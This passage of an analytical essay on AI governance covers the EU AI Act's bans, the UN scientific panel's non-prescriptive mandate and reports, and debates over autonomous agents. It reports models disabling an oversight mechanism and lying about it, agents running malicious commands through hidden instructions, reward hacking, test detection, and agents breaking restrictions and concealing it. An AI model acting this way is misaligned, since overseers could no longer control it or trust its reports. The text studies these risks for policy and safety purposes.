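In the 2026 package, legislators responded to complaints about the burden on business by delaying the high-risk duties, but they also extended the list of prohibitions. A ban on a few products does not affect most companies, whereas risk management and documentation add costs for thousands of them. In this case, banning particular products as harmful was therefore politically easier to defend than the neutral framework.

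### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5 (Pingen, 2025). They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, so nobody could impose one during the first six months that Article 5 applied.

Article 5 seems to have led to no publicised fines in its first year, but that is weak evidence about whether it works. Companies may have quietly withdrawn products because of the ban, or authorities may not have been looking for violations. Several member states were late in appointing authorities.

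Some of the practices banned in Article 5 were probably already illegal under older laws. In 2024, before the ban on scraping took effect, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under the EU's data protection law for building its database of faces. For such practices, the ban mainly adds a larger fine and a clearer prohibition, so a company can no longer argue that scraping faces would be acceptable with better paperwork.

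### Too narrow or too broad

Civil rights organisations mostly think the list has too many loopholes. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* describes the exceptions for police and border control. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter, but they can seek authorisation to use it in cases of terrorism and other serious crimes. In January 2025 more than two dozen organisations and individuals asked the Commission to put fundamental rights at the centre of its guidelines, according to Statewatch's *EU: Human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines*.

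The European digital rights network EDRi argued in an open letter that the ban on untargeted scraping leaves loopholes. It also wanted the ban on predicting crime to cover systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk, including the risk assessments in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa. The Commission's guidelines partly addressed such criticism by calling for a narrow reading of the exclusions, as Pingen notes. But guidelines cannot remove an exception in the Act itself, and in Article 5 legislators deliberately permitted live facial recognition for several police purposes.

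The opposite complaint is that broad bans with large fines may deter companies from offering lawful products. An insurer or employer that profiles people would learn from the Covington summary that "certain kinds of profiling" might count as social scoring, and that only a court can settle the matter. Facing a possible fine of 7% of turnover, a cautious company would drop the product, even if a court would have allowed it. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, Commission officials presented the guidelines as a way to provide legal certainty, which suggests that the uncertainty was real. It is difficult to find out how many lawful products companies have abandoned, because there is little evidence of products that never launched.

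For some of the bans, addressing one of these complaints makes another worse, as with false positives and false negatives in Douglas's account of toxicology. The requirement of significant harm protects ordinary advertising from the ban on manipulation, but also protects manipulators whose victims cannot prove what they lost. Dropping the requirement would catch more manipulators but alarm more advertisers. Worked examples can reduce both errors a little, which is a good reason for guidelines to be long.

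Closing the police exceptions would involve no such trade-off, because the only companies with lawful products it would burden are those that sell surveillance equipment to the police. The exceptions exist because governments wanted to keep the technology for themselves. That weakens the moral force of the list, since the states that wrote it tell companies that certain systems are unacceptable while reserving the right to use some of them.

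## The UN scientific panel and its mandate not to prescribe policy

The European Union's experts could recommend whatever they agreed on, whereas the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research for all member states but may not tell them what to do. The panel's first report, published in July 2026, mostly keeps to that rule. In a few places, though, the panel comes close to judging a kind of AI, and in one of them it argues against a ban.

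### What the panel may say

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created the panel in August 2025. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. After an open call, the secretary-general proposes a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

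The panel's main task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter briefs on particular topics as it sees fit. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) already contained the phrase, and the final resolution does not define it. On a natural reading, the panel may tell governments that a kind of AI is dangerous, how dangerous it is, and what each possible response would probably achieve, but not which response to choose. The mandate therefore covers hazard findings and conditional warnings but not discouragement. The panel's own version of the phrase is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which a lawyer could read as leaving it free to advise companies, but the co-chairs say the panel makes no recommendations.

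The resolution also confines the panel to non-military AI, so it cannot discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which had been on the European experts' list of concerns. The panel's job is to analyse existing research, so if nobody has studied a danger, it can point out the gap but has no mandate to do the research itself.

Governments don't edit the panel's text or have to approve it, though the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. Approval lets governments weaken a summary, but it also makes the result harder for them to disown, an advantage the AI panel lacks. States can still influence the panel in other ways. The resolution invites them, along with companies and foundations, to support the panel with voluntary contributions,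 and the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027.

### The vote on the members

UN General Assembly records show that the resolution passed without a vote. But on 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

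The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting on AI governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of panel members had not been transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies.

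Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's summary includes no reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's positions.

The panel had published nothing by then and its mandate ruled out prescribing policy, but the United States still treated it as a step towards regulation. A promise of neutrality does little to win over a government that doesn't want the panel to exist, and US companies build many of the leading models.

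Neutrality may have helped win over other governments. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, and it is hard to imagine the same majority for a panel that could recommend bans. But these states had other reasons too. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, welcomed the list and stressed that selection should be inclusive and ensure regional diversity. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the European Union stressed scientific independence in the 2025 debate. Britain asked in 2026 for published rules on how the panel would write reports and handle differences of opinion. In the UN's summaries of the two debates, no government mentions the rule against prescribing policy. The vote is therefore only weak evidence that neutrality wins political support, and it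 clearly did not win over the United States.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to the UN's web page for the report, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In the report, the panel (2026) promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This promise concerns how the panel weighs evidence, and a balanced analysis could still conclude that some kind of AI does far more harm than good. Only the rule against prescribing policy limits what the panel may say after reaching that conclusion.

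The table places the panel's statements about particular kinds of AI on the scale from description to prohibition.

| Subject | What the panel writes | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | They "create different trade-offs" | Description |
| Self-improving agents | A long-term prospect | Description, with a hazard finding elsewhere |
| Systems optimised for engagement | They "are not neutral" | Hazard finding |
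| Task-specific AI | "Easier to govern in high-stakes domains than general-purpose AI" | Between hazard finding and discouragement |
| Persuasive systems | The machinery of persuasion needs regulating | Discouragement |
| Generative AI for minors | A total ban "would conflict with" useful applications | Verdict against a prohibition |
| Systems that could cause a catastrophe | Society should "not build and deploy" them | Discouragement of an undefined class |

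The panel comes close to ranking two development paths when it compares task-specific with general-purpose AI. A task-specific system does one job, such as finding signs of eye disease in pictures of the retina. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for one such disease, with good results because a network of clinics could treat those who needed it. Diagnostic systems like this also fit existing medical regulation, but general-purpose chatbots fit it badly because people ask them about their health whether or not the chatbots are approved for that use. About one chatbot conversation in four touches on health or wellness. The panel says that "guardrails are needed" against inadvertent clinical use of general-purpose AI, and that task-specific tools are "safer and easier to assess" in some settings.

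A health ministry could reasonably take this comparison as advice on what to buy. The panel is not telling developers which systems to build, though, because it limits the comparison to certain settings and never suggests that they should make fewer general-purpose systems.

The panel uses the phrase "not neutral" in a sentence about culture, which says that systems optimised for engagement and scale embed the assumptions of English speakers and rich countries, and can marginalise most of the world's population. It objects more forcefully to manipulative design in other chapters, where it calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". It cites research in which further training after the initial stage made models up to 51% more persuasive, and careful prompting added another 27%. It also links sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, to several deaths,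 though partly based on allegations in lawsuits.

The panel then writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the machinery of persuasion. This is a recommendation in the ordinary sense. It also targets a development path, because whether a system is manipulative depends largely on how developers train and design it. The panel doesn't say what form the regulation should take, which may be why 40 people could accept the sentence.

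The panel judges a design more subtly when it reports a fair comparison. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, while a tutoring system that gave hints and led students through each step improved it by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, but the hints reduced this harm. A school that reads this account can tell which design to prefer without a recommendation from the panel. Pielke would probably call this honest brokering, since the panel presents two options and their effects.

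In its remark about minors, the panel argues against a policy instead of brokering. Several rich countries are debating age checks and limits on risky features for young users. The panel objects that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care, and "will not protect adults". The second objection is odd because a child safety law is meant to protect children. The first fairly describes a drawback, but whether it outweighs the protection is a question of values, which the mandate leaves to governments. The panel also chose to argue against the most extreme version of the policy. It does not argue for a ban on any named kind of AI, so its neutral stance tends to favour permission on this subject.

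In its passage on AI agents, the panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also reports that attackers could make coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. It calls agents "a step change that demands action". The passage ends with the broadest verdict in the report, that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting must ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm".

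Taken literally, that sentence could rule out a great deal. The panel writes elsewhere that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, so the leading agents arguably have the potential the sentence describes. But the sentence could also mean only that catastrophes are bad. The panel gives no test for catastrophic potential and doesn't say who would apply one. The EU's ethics guidelines had a similar weakness, since they told developers not to proceed without an acceptable trade-off but named no system that failed this test. The panel returned to agents in a separate brief in September 2026.

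Self-improving AI, which those guidelines left to a footnote, shows how far expert opinion had moved since 2019. The UN panel's report lists self-improving agents among AI's likely long-term developments. In another chapter, it notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that this feedback loop makes loss of control more likely. The hazard finding that nearly split the European group is now a routine part of a UN report. But the panel does not ask whether anyone should pursue self-improvement.

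### Agreement among forty people

In its disclaimer, the panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, described a stricter standard, calling the report the minimum on which all the members agreed. It was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", she said, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the press briefing. The members had written it in about a month and a half, and Ressa said that "the most contested findings demand the most evidence and the most negotiation".

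This is a choice about inductive risk, the chance of error that Douglas found at every stage of research. If members ask for more evidence whenever a finding is contested, they will publish fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. That may be right for a new panel that has to earn trust, but a minister who mistakes the report's lower limit for a best estimate will underrate the danger. A co-chair warned at a press conference that the report should be read as a lower limit, but people who read only the report would miss that warning.

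The other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, defended the mandate by arguing that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing. "When they mix, the truth gets distorted," he told reporters, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He said the panel's work would become "very politicized" if it made recommendations. He is probably right that politics is a danger, though by Rudner's argument the panel's demand for extra evidence was already partly a value judgement.

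Reporters still pressed the panel for recommendations. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. An AFP reporter pointed out that decades of describing climate change had not stopped it, and asked whether the panel should at least say which direction could end in disaster. Bengio answered that many scientists, including him and Ressa, take part in policy debates outside the panel. Ressa said that being non-prescriptive made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", although the United States had voted against the panel five months earlier.

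Later in the same briefing, she called the passage on the machinery of persuasion the report's "strongest directional claim" and explained it as "you regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself". The co-chair was presenting one of the panel's findings as an instruction to governments, shortly after saying that the panel didn't give any.

### What the co-chairs said for themselves

The co-chairs also published their own message, which the United Nations (2026) called "personal" in its press release and posted on the same web page as the report. In it they condemn the race for competitive advantage as "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. They write that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination" and that the sovereignty of most nations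 is at stake.

The report covers some of the same ground in a flatter tone. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and says that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture". It presents domination as a possible result of this concentration, while the co-chairs treat it as already under way and blame the race for it. The co-chairs criticize how AI is being developed, in competition and with a few companies and governments deciding its course, but they don't name a kind of AI that developers should abandon.

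Only some of what Ressa and Bengio said was labelled "personal". The official press release quotes Ressa as saying that humanity will miss the gains AI promises if the world keeps to its present trajectory, and that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. At the briefing, Bengio described another way to develop AI, with a heavy focus on honest and factual answers, which might not be the most profitable. He said people could collectively choose it because the technology is not "some God-given thing". This is the closest either came at the launch to naming a better development path, and the report contains nothing so direct.

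This division lets the panel keep a text that Chinese, Russian and American members can all sign, while its best-known members can still tell the public what worries them. But outsiders may confuse the report with the members' personal statements. Media Rights Agenda, for example, quotes the personal message before the findings, then treats the neutral report as a set of demands, writing that it "called on governments and developers" to build human rights into AI. In September, an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), reported that the UN panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. That warning is hard to reconcile with a co-chair's talk of risks to the species, and it leaves the public to guess which view is the panel's.

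### Who makes the choices

The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) thinks that using neutral wording means taking a political side. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* compares official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes AI systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither a designer nor an objective. Salvaggio argues that policymakers who rely on such a definition will overlook the people who decide what the systems do.

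He is right about the definition, though the OECD dropped humans from its own definition before the panel did. The rest of the report is better than he suggests. He quotes a sentence in which the panel blames design and deployment decisions for most of the harm from systems of influence, and calls it an exception, but there are others. The panel reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that decisions about training data, safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". It also says that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

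His complaint holds better for the passages about people who came to harm. The panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", which attributes the behavior to the chatbots rather than their developers. It describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after an "engagement-driven AI model" drew him into a fantasy, but never names the company that made the model. Yet it names Anthropic when it describes how the Mythos model found software flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. Pending lawsuits might explain the caution, but the panel still credits a company for a success without blaming any company for the boy's death.

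Salvaggio also says the report uses language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. This is only partly true, since the Turkish tutoring system and Mythos are counterexamples.

None of these faults follows from the rule against prescribing policy. "The company trained its chatbot to keep users talking" would be a statement of fact, if the evidence supports it, and not a recommendation. The panel could fix most of what Salvaggio criticizes without changing its mandate by saying who did what.

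### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Bengio and Ressa told reporters that governments would supply the missing recommendations. "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva," Ressa said, meaning the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) said governments, companies, academics and civil society would spend the two days discussing how to regulate AI. More than 30 of the panel's 40 members planned to attend.

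The resolution gives the Dialogue a smaller role than Ressa's remark implies. Participants discuss international cooperation and share lessons, the panel presents its annual report, and two co-chairs appointed for the occasion write a summary. The resolution has no procedure for governments to adopt or reject the panel's findings, and it doesn't require them to respond. Only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The scientists had therefore left the verdicts to a meeting with no procedure for reaching them. Governments could still act on the report at home without waiting for the Geneva meeting.

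Guterres expressed some of the urgency that the panel could not. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, as UN News (2026) reported. He did not say what they should do. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so a government that wanted a clearer answer could ask it to compare, for example, the risks of agents with those of systems that only answer questions. The panel's mandate would allow it to report its findings and leave the choice to the government.

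### Legitimacy and credibility

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the panel has to balance legitimacy and credibility. Governments regard a scientific body as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and represents their circumstances. Its credibility depends on rigour and freedom to publish evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but a body with no ties to governments may produce findings that nobody in power uses.

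During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, and rich countries firmly opposed it. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not say how the panel should set its procedures. Oweke wrote this in June 2026, before the report came out, so readers can check his worries against the published report.

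The panel did rather well on legitimacy without government guidance. Three of the eight sections in its evidence chapter deal with the concentration of AI in a few countries and what the others lack. It reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The report also covers concerns that China and Iran had raised. China had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran had asked for the voice of developing countries to be heard.

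The effect on credibility is more mixed. No government had a veto, but the panel often writes as cautiously as if one did. It describes robocalls that cloned the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without saying who or where, and identifies Romania's annulled presidential election only in a footnote. It also reports that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, without naming any of the countries.

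The report also shows signs of haste. In the summary, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In a later chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, covers only the United States and starts from 1940. A longer review would probably have caught this small slip. However, an AI panel that took as long as the IPCC or IPBES would describe systems nobody used any more. According to Oweke, the IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment and IPBES about three.

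Oweke also worries about the panel's independence from industry, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The resolution allows private donations if they are disclosed, and requires members to disclose their interests. Disclosure lets outsiders see such ties but doesn't remove them. Neutrality doesn't protect the panel from suspicion either. If it declines to condemn any kind of AI, critics can say that it is obeying its mandate or that it is pleasing its donors, and the report would look the same in both cases.

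## Autonomous agents: neutral reports and their chair's personal position

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel and the report both describe the dangers of AI agents, but neither is allowed to tell developers to stop building them. Speaking for himself, Bengio argues that companies train agents in a dangerous way and should build a different kind of AI. Other researchers would rule out only the most autonomous agents. A large group of experts that Singapore convened in 2026 wants to manage agents through shared practices.

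### A report that may not recommend

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries, the EU and the UN agreed on a scientific review of advanced AI. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was inspired by the IPCC and makes no policy recommendations, "as requested". The writers therefore left out recommendations because they were asked to, and they may well have strong opinions about policy.

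The British government commissioned the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Government nominees, companies and civil society groups comment on a draft, but the writers decide which comments to accept, so governments do not control the text. The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, though a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent his views.

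Bengio and colleagues deal with disagreement by describing each camp and citing its work. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

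This method gives a minister more information than the UN panel's approach of publishing only what all its members accept, because it includes the extreme views. Its weakness is that the word "some" could mean five experts or most of the field.

### What the 2026 edition says about agents

The writers worry mainly that agents give people fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage. An agent can act on its own bad idea, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it. When they wrote, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of the tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents have since completed much longer tasks.

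Loss of control would require three things: an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The report describes early signs of the first two in laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report concludes, based only on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

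The writers describe a trade-off for policymakers. Keeping agents out of critical settings such as power grids may reduce their benefits, while allowing them in may increase the risk if safeguards fail. This leaves the choice to governments, as the mandate requires, but only the choice of where to use agents and what to let them do. The chapter on loss of control hardly discusses whether developers should make agents at all. The closest it comes to an alternative is two sentences about research on "non-agentic" AI, which would predict without acting and could help to oversee agents. By Pielke's standard, an honest broker would have given that option more space.

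### Which governments backed it

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of the advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The countries included China, India, Britain, France, Japan and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States.

The 2025 edition named the US Commerce Department. Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. Nobody has established whether they objected to the content or were just withdrawing from international agreements, as the United States did that January from the Paris climate accord and the World Health Organization. American companies stayed involved, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all listed as reviewers.

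The rule against recommending policy applied to both editions, so it can't explain why the United States backed one edition but not the other. China's support is only weak evidence in the rule's favour, since nominating an expert commits a government to very little. The report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or of the governments that supported it.

### Bengio's case against training agents

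Bengio made his own case, with co-authors, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper's argument starts with how developers build agents. They first train a model to imitate human writing, which can teach it human habits such as deceit. They then reward it for completing tasks, which teaches it to do whatever earns the reward, even if the developers wanted something else.

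The safety report describes two experiments that illustrate the problem. In one, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were not correct any more often. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal could therefore have reason to resist shutdown and to hide that it is doing so. A wrong goal does little harm in a weak system, but more capable agents would be better at both resisting and hiding. Bengio and his co-authors conclude that developers should not keep working towards general agents that match or exceed human abilities while nobody can reliably give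 such agents the right goals or check which goals they have.

They propose a "Scientist AI" instead. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. It would answer in probabilities and have no goals to pursue in the world. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and developers could use it as a guardrail that checks what an agent is about to do.

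Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. The Scientist AI gives a 95% probability to the theory that the folder holds spare copies, in which case deleting it is harmless, and 5% to the theory that it holds a company's only backup, in which case deleting it is certain to do harm. The overall probability of harm is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 5%. If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. An agent that acted on the likeliest theory would have gone ahead. (The numbers are invented.)

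This discourages a development path defined more by training than by use. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build the alternative, a Scientist AI.

A good question-answering system can easily be turned into an agent. A user could ask it for the best next move towards a goal, carry out the answer and ask again, and a simple program could repeat this thousands of times an hour. The proposal therefore needs rules about how people use the system, as well as a safer way to train it. Companies also sell agents because customers want work done, and a system that only answers questions leaves the work to the customer. Bengio and his co-authors expect some developers to build agents anyway, which is why they offer the guardrail. But a guardrail makes agents safer to sell, so it might speed up the development they want to discourage.

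### Five levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also judge a class of AI systems, but a narrower one. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They sort systems by how much control people give up.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
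| Router | Which of two or more set paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, how, and whether to continue | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, unless outside limits hold |

To assess the levels, they collected product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and drew 14 values from them, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. For each value, they asked how the benefits and risks change as autonomy rises. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance can save its user more time, and one that can search more widely may find more relevant information. But risks to safety, security and privacy also grow, and errors accumulate over a long series of steps.

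Mitchell and colleagues' argument about security best explains why they draw the line at the fifth level. At the first four, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open a breach its developers never anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues also want a person always to be able to overrule the system. They recall that in 1980 American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and that people discovered the error by checking other systems.

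They consider the view that fully autonomous AI might help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. They reply that even artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it, should stay under some human control, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That is a little too strong, because many of the benefits in their own analysis grow with autonomy. They argue more convincingly that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

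A bigger problem is that the paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways. In its table, it is one that creates and runs new code, so the verdict would condemn the coding agents that programmers now use every day. The text adds that the agent does so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt a coding agent confined to a secure test environment. The verdict then depends on whether the confinement works, and a developer may find that out only after it has failed.

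A multi-step agent that can use only a fixed set of tools passes Mitchell and colleagues' test. Bengio still worries about such an agent if developers trained it by reward, because it may have learned the wrong goal. A regulator who wanted to name agents as a harmful path would have to choose between Mitchell and colleagues' definition and Bengio's. The first is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a program runs code that its model wrote, but nobody can yet reliably determine an agent's goals.

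### Standards instead of a verdict

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the main alternative to discouraging agents. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann describe it as "not a policy document". A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents.

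Three of the principles apply to design: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. Three more apply to testing and release: validated deployment, resilience to attack, and stability when many agents interact. The other four apply once an agent is running: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. For example, an agent that books business trips might have a payment card with a low limit but no access to the company's bank account. The airline could check whose agent it was, the company could read a log of what it had done, and an employee could stop it partway through a booking.

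The case for this approach is partly commercial. Casper and Mindermann say that worries about reliability and security are among the main bottlenecks to adoption, so safer agents should also sell better. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, made a similar argument at a summit in Delhi in February, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). She said Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but could not have a thriving airport without caring how others build and maintain aircraft. She also warned that badly targeted rules could slow innovation while giving citizens "a false promise" of protection.

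The comparison with aircraft is attractive because aviation became safe through standards and investigations, while airlines kept flying. The Singapore document offers some support for it, since many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. If so, developers mostly need stronger reasons to use them, and discouraging agents altogether would give up large benefits for little added safety.

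But an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Casper and Mindermann report that some models can tell when someone is testing them, and that tendencies to undermine control have become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The value of validated deployment therefore depends on how reliable the validation is. Casper and Mindermann also note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand the oversight. The principles are also at different stages, and those for systems of many agents are still a subject of research.

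Bengio sat on the steering committee. Someone who thinks companies should not train agents the way they do can consistently want those agents to have effective safeguards. Shared principles let such people and the companies agree on a second-best policy, but the document doesn't show how many contributors would have preferred a different one.

### The UN panel's brief on agents

On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on one incident. It describes how AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past their restrictions between May and July and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

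*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws two lessons from the incident. The obvious one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and cover it up. The Singapore principles are the right kind of answer if carelessness caused the incident, but if training caused it, better security would contain such agents only until one found a way around it.

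The panel's second lesson is closer to a verdict on a development path than most of its July report, because the panel traces the danger to how developers make agents. It is still a finding about a hazard, though. The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not predict that it will. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that agents will stay controllable. "Rather than issuing recommendations", it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for decision-makers.

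The panel also defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report does. Its definition covers any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, even if they could later regain control with reasonable effort. This makes a finding about loss of control easier to support, but also easier to mistake for a forecast of catastrophe.

Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, still reported a recommendation. The headline has some basis, since panel member Qinghua Lu says in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". As in July, the people presenting the panel's work were more prescriptive than the panel.

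The sharpest criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treats a company's failure as a fault in its model. In their view, the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Tucker and colleagues also object to describing an agent's written output as "motivated reasoning", because such text only shows what is plausible given the training data and context. They would hold companies liable for the damage, which does not require agreement on contested catastrophic risks.

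Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the EU's expert group in 2019 over a passage on long-term risks, so her position has been fairly consistent. She and her co-authors also want a verdict, but on a company's conduct.

They are right that the wording affects who gets the blame. Yet an agent that conceals its actions is hard to supervise whether or not it has anything like a motive, and the panel states that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The real disagreement is about the remedy. A court can make a company pay for the harm its agents did without settling any theory of misalignment, and that prospect may make other companies more careful. But the panel points out that causation and reasonable care are hard to prove for advanced AI, and that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. Liability therefore works much better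 for a breach of two companies' systems than for a disaster that bankrupts the defendant.

### Can the chair also campaign?

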